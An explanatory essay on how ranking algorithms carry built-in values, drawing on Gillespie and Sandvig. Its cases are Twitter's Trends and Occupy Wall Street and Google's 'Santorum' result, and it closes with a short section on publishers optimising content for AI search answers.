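# How Algorithms Come to Carry Values That Users Take for Granted: The Work of Tarleton Gillespie and of Christian Sandvig and Colleagues

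## What it means for a technical system to carry values

Search engines, social media feeds, recommendation lists and advertising systems choose what people see. They cannot show everything, so each applies a rule for selecting a few items from a great many, and any such rule rests on a judgement about what is relevant, popular, normal or worth showing. Engineers and managers at a company usually make those judgements. A computer then applies the rule millions of times a day, and users see the results but not the judgement behind them. A technical system carries values in the sense that people built judgements into it, and those judgements still shape what it produces, whether or not anyone thinks about them any more.

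Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar who taught at Cornell University and now works at Microsoft Research, came to the subject through a project on how platforms deal with sex, violence and hate speech. He described the project in a 2014 interview with the journalism site Nieman Lab. Besides the obvious method, deletion, Gillespie noticed that the software that fetches what a user searched for can also keep away what the company thinks the user would rather not see. When he announced the essay that grew out of this work, he called this quiet steering more troubling than deletion. The essay, *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), addresses the wider question of how people came to trust software as a guide to what there is to know, and what political choices they accept along with it.

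Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and three colleagues at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort, wanted to examine the algorithm itself. They were a social scientist, an artist, a computer scientist and an applied mathematician. *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) asked what an analyst has to know to decide whether the algorithm in a computer system is itself improper, unethical or illegal. Other researchers had warned against this sort of inspection, arguing that an algorithm makes little sense apart from the people and institutions around it. The four replied that analysts can learn from the technical details of particular code. In their two opening cases, both about photographing dark skin, a technology became "the vehicle for embedded human social dynamics", although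 probably nobody involved had meant it to.

Both projects had precedents. In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and structures can embody arrangements of power. Introna and Nissenbaum made a similar point about the web in 2000. They argued that search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of site and left out others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and they doubted that the market would correct this.

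Discussions of systems carrying values often conflate three questions: whether a system contains a particular assumption, whether people have stopped noticing it, and who or what is responsible for it. Answering one may not help answer the others. For example, a researcher might learn from a company's own help page that an assumption is present, but still not know whether any user has ever thought about it.

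### Algorithms and the assumptions inside them

Sandvig and colleagues note that "Google's algorithm" can loosely mean all of the company's software, or even the software together with the staff, strategies, data centres and electricity. Computer scientists use "algorithm" more narrowly, though they have had trouble defining it. In 1966 two readers wrote to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, to ask for definitions of "algorithm" and "formula" and the difference between them. Hartmut Huber answered that an algorithm is a finite sequence of rules that turns input into output in a finite number of steps, but he also applied the word to programs written in an algorithmic language. Donald Knuth excluded programs, defining an algorithm as "an abstract method for computing some function" and a program as one embodiment of it.

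Gillespie's definition is close to the narrow one. An algorithm is a specified procedure that turns input data into a desired output, and a patient person could carry it out by hand. He adds that the procedure specifies a problem as well as the steps for solving it. This matters because much of the judgement goes into defining the problem. "System" is the better word for a whole platform, including its software and staff.

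These distinctions help when someone asks which part of a technology carries a value. Consider a list of topics that are popular right now. The goal might be to show people what others are excited about. The algorithm might compare this hour's mentions of each topic with the usual number. The program is the code that does this on a particular company's computers. The system also includes the employees who decide that swear words will never appear on the list, even when they are popular. A person could approve of the goal and object to the algorithm, or approve of both and object to the employees' decision. Sandvig and colleagues insist that the ethics of a goal and the ethics of the procedure that serves it are different questions.

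In algorithmic mediation, algorithms select, order and shape information as it passes between people. Gillespie pointed out in the Nieman Lab interview that newspaper editors, music reviewers and compilers of pop charts have long mediated between the public and what it might read or hear. He uses the term "public relevance algorithms" for the newer mediators, the algorithms that select what information counts as most relevant to people.

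An encoded assumption is a judgement about what matters or what is normal that somebody has built into a system's data, criteria or defaults. Gillespie gives two examples from the history of web search. Early search engines counted how often the words of a query appeared on each page, on the assumption that a page which repeats a word is probably useful to someone looking for it. Google's PageRank counted links from other pages and gave more weight to links from pages that themselves attracted many, on the assumption that a page is valuable if other people, especially well-regarded ones, have pointed to it. Both assumptions are sensible guesses, but they produce different rankings of the same web.

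An encoded assumption need not be wrong or sinister, and it may be unavoidable, because something has to go into the formula. The worry is that people will later stop seeing the assumption as a choice and treat it as the way things are. This process is called naturalisation, and a dispute from 2011 is a useful case in which to look for it.

### Twitter's Trends list and Occupy Wall Street

Twitter, now X, introduced its Trends list in the summer of 2008. By late 2011 the list showed ten terms that Twitter's software drew from some 250 million tweets a day, and users could view it for the whole world or for a country or city they chose. That autumn the Occupy Wall Street movement set up camp in Zuccotti Park in Manhattan to protest the power of the financial industry. Its supporters used Twitter heavily and expected #occupywallstreet to make the list, but it did not appear on the list for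 New York.

MPR News' *Is Twitter censoring Occupy Wall Street?* (2011) reported that political organisers increasingly suspected Twitter of leaving their hashtags out of its trending topics. The pattern did look odd. According to Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011), #OccupyWallStreet had trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco but not in New York, and #OccupyBoston had trended in many American cities but never in Boston.

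Twitter denied blocking anything. WikiLeaks supporters had made the same complaint in December 2010, and Twitter had replied that Trends was never a list of the most popular topics. Carolyn Penner, who wrote the reply, is quoted in IT Pro's *Twitter defends WikiLeaks trending absence* as saying that "Twitter favours novelty over popularity." Twitter explained that a topic enters Trends when the volume of tweets about it rises dramatically, so a popular term can fail to enter if conversation about it is not speeding up enough compared with an average day.

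Some invented numbers make the effect plain. Topic A usually draws 100 mentions an hour and suddenly draws 2,000. Topic B draws 20,000 an hour, today and every day. By volume B is ten times the size of A. But suppose the algorithm scores each topic by dividing its present rate by its usual rate:

- Topic A: 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20
- Topic B: 20,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1

Topic A goes to the top of the list and topic B does not get on it.

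Topic C starts at 100 mentions an hour and grows by 10 per cent a day. After 32 days it has passed 2,000 an hour, the level that A reached in one jump. Its score depends on which earlier period counts as "usual". C scores 1.1 against the day before, on every day of its rise. By day 32 it scores about 1.4 against the average of the preceding week, and about 17, nearly as much as A, against its level 30 days earlier. Somebody has to decide how far back the comparison reaches, and that decision determines how slowly a movement can grow and still count as a trend.

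Twitter's real formula is secret and certainly more complicated, but topic C closely resembles Occupy Wall Street. Gilad Lotan of SocialFlow, a social media company, analysed the movement's hashtags in October 2011 and found that their steady growth had hurt their chances of trending. He also found that supporters had hurt those chances by splitting their conversation among many hashtags, and that the hashtags faced competition for the ten trending places from #ThankYouSteve, a tribute to the late Steve Jobs, and from Kim Kardashian's wedding.

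A month later, the police cleared Zuccotti Park overnight, creating a sort of natural experiment. Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011) recorded that "The NYPD", "Foley Square", "Broadway and Pine" and a misspelling of the park's name shot onto the list, while the main hashtag stayed off. A growth score would produce this result, since people had rarely tweeted about Foley Square before that night and had tweeted #occupywallstreet for two months. The result does not strictly rule out censorship, because the list would have looked the same if the company had suppressed only the main hashtag. But that explanation is implausible, since a company trying to censor the movement would have had little reason to let terms about its eviction trend.

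Gillespie did not think Twitter was censoring the protesters either. In *Can an algorithm be wrong?*, the version of his essay that he posted on Culture Digitally during the controversy, he pointed out that Twitter had been happily taking credit for its part in recent uprisings and had left the tweets in full view. He was more interested in why the protesters suspected censorship. On this reading, they distrusted Twitter but still assumed that its list was otherwise an accurate measure of what the public was talking about, so a term could be missing only if somebody had removed it.

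The inference is clever, but it probably fits some protesters better than others. Several critics analysed the results to try to work out the criteria, which people don't do with an instrument they trust. People can also shout "censorship" without any idea of what Trends measures, and Gillespie himself allows that some did so out of frustration or to show that they belonged. Still, many of those who complained seem to have treated Trends as a simple popularity count, about three years after its launch and well after Twitter had explained that it wasn't one.

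The shorter published version, Gillespie's *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?* (2012), lists seven reasons why a term might be missing from Twitter's trending list. Twitter might be censoring it. It might be less popular than its supporters believe. It might be popular but steady, or be surging in a way the algorithm does not detect. Celebrity news might have crowded it out, either legitimately or because fans had gamed the list. Or it might never have trended because it lacked the extra attention that a place on the list can bring. Outsiders could not tell these apart with certainty, because Twitter kept the criteria and part of the data to itself and there was no independent measure of public interest to compare with the list.

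Twitter's published descriptions mention several criteria besides growth: whether the tweets are new or mostly copies of one post, whether the term has trended before (if so, it faces a higher threshold), and whether its users belong to one tightly connected cluster or to several. Gillespie makes his best case with the last criterion. If 5,000 tweets on one subject come from a single circle of activists who all follow one another, and 5,000 tweets on another come from fifty unconnected circles, 100 from each, Twitter's rule favours the second subject. An engineer could just as easily have written the opposite rule, so that the list alerted everyone to a subject that one small community was discussing intensely. Gillespie thinks such a list would have ranked #occupywallstreet higher.

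He calls the choice a political one, "more Habermas (1989) than Mouffe (2000)". Jürgen Habermas is the philosopher of a shared public sphere in which citizens reason together, while Chantal Mouffe holds that democracy depends on open conflict between groups. Probably no one at Twitter had either of them in mind, but the comparison shows that the system contains an assumption, and it does not require that a neutral list exist. Twitter chose between two workable designs that would have given New Yorkers different pictures of New York.

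### Where Gillespie looks for values

*The Relevance of Algorithms* generalises from cases like this one. Gillespie sets out six politically significant dimensions of public relevance algorithms, a list he calls provisional. Trends fits most of them well.

Gillespie begins with patterns of inclusion, the choices made about data before any ranking takes place. Someone has to collect the data, sort it into categories and discard some of it. Twitter permitted profanity in tweets but left it out of the Trends calculation. In 2009, more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales rankings because an error put them in the "adult" category. The error exposed Amazon's deliberate policy of giving adult books no sales rank, which few customers would have learned of otherwise.

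Cycles of anticipation are the ways platforms try to know their users in advance. A provider has only the traces of a person that its software can read. Hunch.com, a recommendation service, boasted that it could predict a user's preferences with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy from the answers to five questions. That was accurate enough for its purposes, and it left out whatever the questions missed. Designers may also assume that some users' habits are universal. Trends is a weak example of anticipation because, in the form Gillespie describes, it varied by place and not by person.

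Engineers have no independent measure of which results are most relevant, so they decide which ones look right and adjust the software until it delivers them, or they treat a quick click with no further search as a sign that the user was satisfied. Providers keep the criteria vague, partly to hold off competitors but mostly to hold off people who would exploit them. Gillespie concludes that disputes over these evaluations of relevance have "no solid ground upon which to fall back", because an accusation of bias implies an unbiased judgement that nobody possesses. This goes a little too far, because in his own argument about clusters he successfully criticises Trends by comparing its list with another possible one. Some complaints also need no theory of relevance. An advertisement disguised as a search result, for example, is objectionable whatever the right ranking would have been.

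Gillespie uses "the promise of algorithmic objectivity" to mean the provider's assurance that results are impartial because a machine produced them. He calls the hands-off algorithm "a carefully crafted fiction". Twitter, for example, described its trends as automatically generated, yet it added terms from promotional partners to the list and kept other terms off. Gillespie compares the promise to objectivity in journalism, which also wins trust for a process the audience cannot inspect, though journalists base their claim on training and professional norms rather than on the absence of human involvement. He thinks the providers are sincere, and he takes Google's declaration that its users trust its objectivity as a deeply ingrained belief. If he is right, providers too may no longer notice the assumptions they build into their systems.

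Gillespie replaces the idea that algorithms have "effects" on people with "entanglement with practice", in which users adapt to the algorithm and its makers respond to them in turn. People add hashtags so that Twitter's software will pick up their posts. Teenagers were known to put unrelated brand names in Facebook updates in the hope of wider circulation. Music pirates spelled an artist's name "Britny Speers" to evade the record industry's software. Gillespie calls content "algorithmically recognisable" when its makers have shaped it so that an algorithm will notice and promote it, and the long fight over Google's top result for one American senator's name shows how far this shaping can go. Professional optimisers test and reverse-engineer the criteria, and advertisers get some information about how the algorithm works, but most users guess. That inequality is one reason researchers later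 proposed audits, which are systematic tests by outsiders.

The last dimension is the production of calculated publics, groups that exist as groups only because an algorithm computed and displayed them. Amazon tells shoppers what "customers like you" have bought, but nobody joined that group and only Amazon knows who is in it. Twitter's list of what New York is talking about produces a calculated public too. An opinion poll also makes a claim about the public, and its weak point is extrapolation, because a sample of a thousand or so must stand for everyone. Twitter could count all its users, but it counted only its users, and it wanted a list that would keep people reading rather than an accurate census. The missing hashtag therefore hurt the Occupy protesters beyond the lost publicity, because a list presented as showing what their city cared about had excluded them from the city's public.

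### How a choice comes to look like a fact

The term "naturalisation" in this field owes much to Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whose book *Sorting Things Out* (1999) studies classification schemes, including the international classification of diseases. They say an object becomes natural to a community when its members forget the circumstances that produced it and the work that keeps it going. Their example is the light switch. People in industrial countries do not marvel at it or think about the power station; they only want to know where it is. Bowker and Star treat naturalisation as a matter of degree that also depends on membership, so a thing can be natural to one community and strange to another. It may never become natural, or may not stay so, and the process never quite finishes because newcomers who find the thing odd keep arriving.

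Gillespie makes a parallel claim about Google, whose search engine works on the premise that knowledge is relevant when the public has ratified it. The engine also gives extra weight to the opinions of people the public has ratified. He grants that this is "not a fundamentally flawed way to know", though it is one particular way and has blind spots. Billions of people use the tool, and most notice only that it works. Gillespie concludes that this success goes some way toward making Google's premise look like the correct one, as trust in the results spreads to the method.

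The two accounts fit together, though not perfectly. Bowker and Star write about forgetting, and a person can only forget what somebody once knew. Most users of Trends never knew the criteria. Until 2010 Twitter had published little or no explanation of them, and what users took for granted was an everyday word, "trend", together with whatever it already meant to them. A light switch also stays put. Twitter could rewrite its algorithm overnight and leave the box on the screen looking the same. In software, then, it may be the label that becomes natural, while the criterion underneath it is free to move. (Not always unobserved. When Twitter changed the algorithm in May 2010 to favour emerging topics, fans of Justin Bieber spotted his disappearance and accused the company of censorship, as OpenNet Initiative's *#iranelection Censored?* recounts.)

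With those differences in mind, one can set out the process as a series of steps, using Trends throughout.

1. Somebody chooses a criterion. Twitter decided that emerging topics were "the most interesting" ones and designed the list to find them.
2. Engineers automate it. From then on nobody decides, case by case, that a new topic deserves a place and an old one does not. Gillespie describes the result as judgement that is "submerged and automated".
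3. The company gives it a name. "Trends", like "top stories" or "best results", tells users what they should take the list to be measuring, which may differ from what the algorithm calculates.
4. People rely on it. Some users read the ten terms as a straightforward report of what is popular.
5. People adapt to it. Activists choose hashtags with the list in mind, and some users retweet the same message over and over in the hope of trending, which is a mistake, since the algorithm discounts repetition.
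6. The adapted behaviour then seems to confirm the criterion. Topics on the list attract more discussion, and the extra discussion looks like proof that they belonged there.

The last step does the most to prevent doubt. Suppose two topics each have about 2,000 mentions an hour, the list has room for one, and the algorithm picks the first by a tiny margin. If its place on the list brings in another 1,000 mentions, then an hour later the counts are 3,000 and 2,000, and anyone who checks will find that the list had picked the bigger topic. Bowker and Star describe something similar in medicine. Official disease codes record certain facts about a patient's surroundings, such as poor housing, which makes the health effects of those facts much easier to study than the effects of facts that have no code. Research therefore keeps producing results that support the coding scheme.

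The choice, the automation and the naming behind Trends are documented, largely in Twitter's own explanations. The complaints of 2010 and 2011 are decent evidence that some people relied on the list and misread it. The evidence for the loop is weaker. Gillespie wrote in 2012 that a trending term "may be discussed further", but he had conceded in the Culture Digitally version that it was "not in fact clear" whether a place on the list enlarged a topic's audience.

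Nor did the taste for novelty begin with Twitter. Speaking to public radio at the time, Gillespie likened the algorithm to the many news editors who care more about the latest story than about a continuing one, a comparison that KPBS (2011) carried. Nieman Lab made the same point with some discomfort, since its readers are journalists: reporters also value newness over pretty much everything else. The assumption may have passed without much remark in software because a century of newspapers had already made it ordinary. If so, Twitter deserves responsibility for adopting it and for applying it at enormous scale, but hardly for inventing it. (Whether the software itself can bear any of the responsibility depends on one's theory of agency, and sociologists disagree sharply about that.)

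Gillespie proposes a modest remedy. In the Nieman Lab interview he praised Reddit, a discussion site, for letting readers sort the same posts in several ways, such as "hot" or "controversial", and for explaining what each one meant. He would have liked Twitter to show two lists side by side, one of topics discussed across many clusters of users and one of topics concentrated in a single cluster, with a short explanation of the difference. He also wanted users to be able to adjust the ranking themselves and see how the results changed. These changes would make users less likely to mistake one list for the state of the world, though the formula would remain secret.

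The largest claim in this literature is that people who use such tools for long enough come to share the priorities built into them. Gillespie calls this idea "easy to theorize, but substantially more difficult to document". He mentions scholars who have gone further, among them Taina Bucher, who argued that Facebook's ranking of updates encourages users to become the sort of people who comment and click "like", but he declines to rely on what he calls "muscular theories of ideological domination". He claims only that trusted tools offer ways of knowing, and that these reinforce themselves as the tools spread. To document even that, a researcher would need evidence about the software and about what users thought important before and after they used it, compared with people who never used it. The Occupy dispute shows that a fair number of users misunderstood a list of ten terms, but it provides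 no evidence of whether years of reading that list made anyone value novelty more.

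## Google's top result for "Santorum", 2003 to 2012

For most of the period from 2003 to early 2012, Google's top result for "Santorum" was a web page that defined the surname of Rick Santorum, an American politician, as a by-product of anal sex. Gillespie uses the episode in *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017) to study people who want an algorithm to select them. A newspaper columnist and his readers got the page to the top position, whereas the Occupy protesters never got the place they wanted on Twitter's list.

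### How the page reached the top

In April 2003 Rick Santorum was a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, and the Supreme Court was considering state laws against sodomy. In the interview transcribed in Associated Press' *Sen. Rick Santorum's Comments on Homosexuality in an AP Interview* (2003), he argued that a right to consensual sex at home would also mean a right to bigamy, polygamy, incest and adultery. When he then mentioned "man on child, man on dog, or whatever the case may be" while defining marriage, the reporter told him this was "sort of freaking me out".

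Dan Savage, a gay sex columnist, answered with an angry article in the *New York Times*. One of his readers proposed naming a sex act after the senator. Savage received more than 3,000 suggestions, let his readers vote, and announced the winner in June. He posted the definition at santorum.com and spreadingsantorum.com. He also put the words "santorum, senator, rick santorum" into the page's meta tags, hidden labels that search engines read when indexing a page.

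Meta tags were an old trick by then, and links had more effect on a page's ranking. Google counted links in a page's favour, through PageRank, and also treated a link's clickable words, its anchor text, as a clue to what the target page was about. A blogger who turned the word "Santorum" into a link to Savage's page therefore gave Google both kinds of evidence. The method assumed that millions of people were linking separately, for their own reasons. Savage had a syndicated column, a podcast and a following that overlapped with a community of experienced activists, so he could organise as many links as a senator's supporters produced without coordination.

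Journalists often called this a "Google bomb", which is a slightly different tactic. In the best-known Google bomb, people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until a search for the phrase returned it. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer quoted in Search Engine Land's *Should Rick Santorum's "Google Problem" Be Fixed?*, said that a Google bomber makes someone else's site rank, whereas Savage was promoting his own, which is ordinary search engine optimisation. Gillespie agrees that it was not a Google bomb, but he compares Savage's site to martinlutherking.org, which the white supremacist group Stormfront acquired in 1999 and used to post a slanderous profile of King that looked like an encyclopedia entry. For years it was Google's top result for King's name. Under Cutts's distinction, promoting either site would count as ordinary search engine optimisation.

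### What kept it there

Santorum lost his seat in 2006. Many people suspected that the search result had contributed, though Gillespie says this is hard to know. Savage let the site stagnate until September 2010, when he added a blog about Santorum's coming presidential campaign. By then the site's top ranking looked vulnerable. Slate's *Lube Job* (2011) pointed out that Google now gave more weight to timely content, and predicted that news about the candidate would return him to the top of the results within a few months.

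The forecast, though sensible, overlooked how much of the news would be about the search result itself. Reporters needed material for a long primary season and wrote about Santorum's "Google problem", and television comedians joked about it. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *How Do You Solve A Google Problem Like Rick Santorum's?* (2016) recounts how, in February 2011, Eric Sherred, newly hired to run Santorum's digital strategy, saw Stephen Colbert urging viewers to click the links "over and over again". Even an article that condemned Savage could lead readers to search for the result. Savage noted each mention on his blog, which gave the site fresh material and prompted his fans to search again.

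Gillespie observes that the search was part of the joke, as people typed the name to see the obscene page come up first and then perhaps clicked on it. KBIA's *How Rick Santorum's 'Google Problem' Has Endured* (2012) reports that many clicked every day to keep it on top. In the same report, Gabriel Stricker, Google's head of global communications, said that some people found the site "the best answer to their question" and showed this by clicking or linking.

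Gillespie thinks Stricker's remark may mean that Google cares about satisfaction and not meaning, so that whatever people choose is right, or that the word had already changed its meaning for some searchers, who wanted Savage's page. The second reading is plausible because anyone who had heard about the odd result and wanted to see it found it. Danny Sullivan, the journalist who wrote the Search Engine Land article, still thought most searchers wanted the campaign's own site and said the ranking showed poor relevance.

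Clicks alone cannot settle that disagreement. Suppose pages A and B answer a query equally well. Each day 1,000 people make the query and click once. The top page gets 70 per cent of the clicks, only because it is on top, and the page below gets 30 per cent. The search engine ranks the two by total clicks so far. On the first morning the totals are equal, and the software happens to put A first.

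| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 700 | 300 |
| After 10 days | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| After 30 days | 21,000 | 9,000 |

An engineer who checks these figures will find that users choose A more than twice as often as B, although they like the pages equally. If the software had happened to put B first, the figures would have favoured B instead.

Being somewhat better than A would not help B much. Suppose a page's clicks are proportional to its appeal multiplied by 7 in the top slot and by 3 in the second. From the second slot, B gets more clicks than A only if it is more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as appealing. Even then, it has to make up A's lead in total clicks. A campaign can close that gap much faster. After 30 days, A is 12,000 clicks ahead. If a comedian persuades 12,001 viewers to click on B that night, B takes the top slot and, from the next morning, gets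 700 of every 1,000 ordinary clicks, even if those viewers never return.

A standard correction is to divide each page's clicks by the share its slot would normally attract. Then 700 ÷ 0.7 and 300 ÷ 0.3 both give 1,000, which shows the tie. But this makes the comedian's job easier, because the two pages are now level and each click from the second slot counts as more than three clicks. To stop the comedian, somebody at the search engine has to decide not to count those 12,001 people.

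Google's actual formula used many signals besides clicks, and outsiders do not know how it corrected for position in 2012. The role of clicks is well established. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a document from the later *United States v. Google* case that calls data on users' interactions the "raw material" for improving search. The document also describes Google training a system called Navboost on 13 months of this data.

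### Santorum's complaints and Google's answer

In February 2011 Santorum told the newspaper *Roll Call* that he had never contacted Google, and his consultant dismissed the matter as free speech. In July, in *Statement by Senator Santorum on Dan Savage and His Obscene Attack* (Santorum, 2011), he blamed Savage for the fact that "my children cannot Google their father's name", and Gillespie describes a fundraising letter that also attacked Google. In September Santorum asked Google to remove the site, adding that he suspected the company would have done so for Joe Biden.

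Gillespie treats these as three views of what an algorithm is. In the first, no one can intervene in it, or intervening is at least not worth the political risk. In the second, it is something to leave alone and raise money from. Only in the third is the company answerable for the political effects of its results. Acting on that view also hurt Santorum the most, because complaining led more people to look up his name. The Los Angeles Times article *Rick Santorum tries to solve his Google problem* reported that his name had become the sixth-fastest trending search in the country.

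Google refused, saying that its results reflected what was on the web and that anyone who wanted a page removed should contact the page's owner. It said it removed content in very limited cases, such as illegal material and breaches of its guidelines for website owners. Gillespie points out that Google wrote those guidelines and could have changed them. It had demoted the retailers J.C. Penney and Overstock for trying to raise their search rankings in ways it disliked, and after first refusing, it had removed a racist image of Michelle Obama from its image results. But in 2004 it had left an antisemitic site near the top of the results for "Jew", even though the site upset its co-founder Sergey Brin.

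The complaint about political bias does not survive a look at the competition. Sullivan found in September 2011 that Bing, Yahoo and the Chinese search engine Baidu also ranked Savage's page above Santorum's official one. Several companies had adopted similar assumptions about what makes a page relevant, and Santorum blamed only the most famous of them. (Gillespie himself discloses that he now works for Microsoft, which owns Bing, though he did the research beforehand.)

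Search Engine Land's *How Rick Santorum Is Making His "Google Problem" Worse* criticised Santorum's website for following none of the practices search engines recommend. Sherred, however, recalls that his team posted something containing the candidate's name every day, asked friendly bloggers for links, and reached number one a few weeks before the Iowa caucuses of January 2012. But three days after the caucuses, KBIA reported that Savage's site still came right up in a search for the surname. Perhaps Sherred was searching for the full name, or seeing personalised results.

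### The fall in February 2012

On 27 February 2012, Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) announced 40 changes to search, a record for the monthly series. Two days later, according to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*, Savage's page dropped from the top results. At first, Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, ranked first with the same definition. Savage's blog, on the same domain as the page that had dropped, ranked fourth.

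Google told Sullivan that the cause was SafeSearch, its filter for sexual content. One of the 40 changes made "irrelevant adult content" less likely to appear for many queries. But Urban Dictionary's page repeated Savage's words, so it should have fallen at the same time as his. It did fall to fourth place soon afterwards, so the filter may have taken longer to affect it. Gillespie finds it odd that Google had not already flagged the page, but apparently it had, because both sites disappeared when Sullivan set SafeSearch to "strict" in September 2011. The filter could therefore already recognise each page as adult, and the SafeSearch explanation still doesn't show why the new version treated them differently.

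Another change on the list improved the detection of "official" pages, so that many pages Google had wrongly classed as official would lose that status. Rishi Lakhani, a search consultant interviewed in Search Engine Watch's *Spreading Santorum Loses Its Frothy Spot Atop Google* (2012), suspected that this was the real cause and that Google had blamed SafeSearch to avoid exposing how the new detection worked. If Google had long mistaken Savage's page for Santorum's official one, that would explain how a neglected page stayed so high. Gillespie objects that the page ranked highly before Google considered official status. Links could still have raised the page at first, and a later mistake could have kept it there. But Bing, which didn't use Google's classifier, also ranked the page first, so the mistake may not be needed to explain the ranking.

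The third possible cause is Panda, a filter that Google had introduced a year earlier against "shallow and low-quality" sites and refreshed every month. Savage's splash page was certainly shallow. Gillespie objects that the page dropped in the results but stayed in the index, whereas he would expect spam to vanish from it. A better objection may be that the page had already survived a year of Panda refreshes and was no shallower in February than before.

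The remaining explanation is that Google deliberately demoted the site. Google denied this, telling reporters, "We have not manually taken action to change the ranking of the site." Search Engine Watch thought the idea was refuted because SpreadingRomney.com, a similar site about a rival candidate, had not moved, but Google could have helped Santorum without helping Mitt Romney. Stronger evidence against deliberate demotion is that the change put the same definition in first place on another site, which did very little for Santorum. Sullivan raised a subtler possibility, which Hecht quoted the same day in *More on Santorum's Google Rank Change*: Google liked to solve embarrassing cases through general changes, and a general change gives "very good cover" for dealing with a particular site. Google's denial does not rule this out, because it covers only manual action.

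The homepage most likely lost its place in a general revision, whichever of the 40 changes was responsible. Lakhani found that it had no unique content, shared its title with the blog and appeared in Google's index under several addresses. A page with these flaws could easily drop in such a revision. Bing and Yahoo kept it at number one. Gillespie adds that Google's own engineers may not have known the cause.

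Savage did not mind much. He told ABC News that "the damage is done", since by then everybody got the joke without searching (*Santorum's Google Problem*, 2012).

### Views of public debate inside three distinctions

Gillespie thinks the case matters more if Google did not single the page out. Each suspected change required Google to sort pages into categories in advance and for everyone, and each way of sorting favours some view of what good public debate looks like.

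Search engines have a strong reason to separate adult from non-adult material, because showing pornography to a child who searches for "barbie doll" is much worse than making a person who wants sex toys type one more word. But a rule that keeps sexual material away from innocent queries will also push down obscene mockery of politicians, which is an old form of political speech. In trying to protect people from accidental offence, Google adopted a view of where crude satire belongs, though it probably had no wish to clean up politics.

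Preferring official pages to unofficial ones also helps many users, such as those looking for a bank. In a search for a politician, however, it amplifies someone who already has money, staff and access to reporters. Gillespie notes, without recommending it, that an engineer could favor unofficial pages for that reason. He argues, much as he does about clusters on Twitter, that both designs are workable and that there is no neutral option between them.

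The hardest distinction to draw is between political organising and spam. Spammers plant links and simulate traffic to make a page look valued, while activists ask supporters who do value the page to link to it and visit it. Companies that reward customers for posting and writers who send an article to their friends fall between the two. Gillespie concludes that "genuine" and coordinated linking may not be all that different. He goes further than he needs to, because 10,000 links made by a robot are evidence of one person's wishes, whereas 10,000 links made by separate readers at Savage's request are evidence of 10,000 people's. That difference is real, even though a search engine may be unable to detect it from outside. How much weight to give people who acted because somebody asked them to remains a matter of judgement.

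He extends the comparison to Santorum, suggesting that the "man on dog" remark was a sort of "broadcast spam", meant to get attention from television and newspapers. The interview transcript gives this little support, since the phrase comes in the middle of a long, halting answer and reads like improvisation. The general comparison with older media is more convincing, because press officers have always shaped events to suit reporters, and editors have always had to decide which events to reward with coverage.

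### Does this replace the idea of built-in values?

Gillespie uses the case to warn his own field. He says scholars who treat algorithms as hidden mechanisms with built-in values tend to forget the people who run them, assume that secrecy puts algorithms beyond criticism, and picture the outside world as passive and easily manipulated. He would rather study how search engines determine relevance, case by case, while the people being ranked change their behaviour in response. This seems like a retreat from his earlier work, and it is somewhat at odds with Sandvig and his colleagues' argument for examining the algorithm itself.

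He says that "specific political presumptions" motivated the February changes, and that every design has a theory of public discourse "embedded within it". This is nearly word for word the claim that systems contain encoded assumptions, so he does not go as far in his own text as the warning suggests.

In the last days of February 2012, Google's ranking for "Santorum" changed overnight, while Bing's hardly moved. Savage's readers and the press were doing roughly what they had done the week before, so something on Google's side made the difference. A researcher who looked only at users' tactics would have missed it. The events are a rough test of the idea that values lie only in the interplay between a search engine and its users, and they count against it, because on that view a change in Google's criteria alone should have made little difference.

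The same assumption about links in PageRank helped a gay columnist against a conservative senator and helped white supremacists attack the memory of Martin Luther King. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the formula. Gillespie is therefore right to question the inference, common among critics of algorithms, from an assumption in the code to the side it will favour.

His warning therefore refines the claim about encoded values. The assumption built into the system affects its results, but how it affects them depends on who has learned to satisfy it. Adaptation can also make an assumption false. Counting links works best when people link without thinking about Google, and they do this less often as knowledge that Google counts links spreads. Savage's readers understood Google's criteria well enough to use them, so the criteria had not become naturalised for them. But much of the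 joke's effect came from other people who still took the top result to be simply the answer.

### Writing for AI answers

Publishers now face the same problem with AI search tools, which retrieve pages, write an answer from them and cite some of the sources. A publisher who wants readers has to appear in the answer, and even that may bring few visits. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15 per cent clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary. In *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026. Abu-Fadel also reports that outlets are experimenting with ways to become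 more visible in AI answers, but that experts know of no reliable method.

The practice is now called generative engine optimisation. One popular tactic is "chunking", or breaking an article into short pieces, which supposedly suit language models better. Danny Sullivan, who covered the fall of Savage's page as a journalist and later went to work for Google, spoke against it on a company podcast in January 2026. PPC Land's *Google warns against breaking content into chunks for AI* quotes him: "So we don't want you to do that." He explained that Google wants people to write for human readers, not for ranking systems. If Gillespie is right, people will keep writing for ranking systems anyway, because anyone who depends on such a system will try to work out what it rewards.

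Much of this effort may be wasted. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 90 days of answers in two markets, replayed the engines' searches and ran experiments on the step that writes the answer. AI engines cited pages more when the title and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. Among pages of the same website, the commonly recommended practices were not associated with more citations. What an engine's own search retrieved mattered far more than any feature of the page. ChatGPT's search ordered pages quite differently from Google's or Bing's, so a publisher can keep its place in Google and lose it elsewhere. In *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, Crowe (2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90 per cent while their Google rankings stayed stable.

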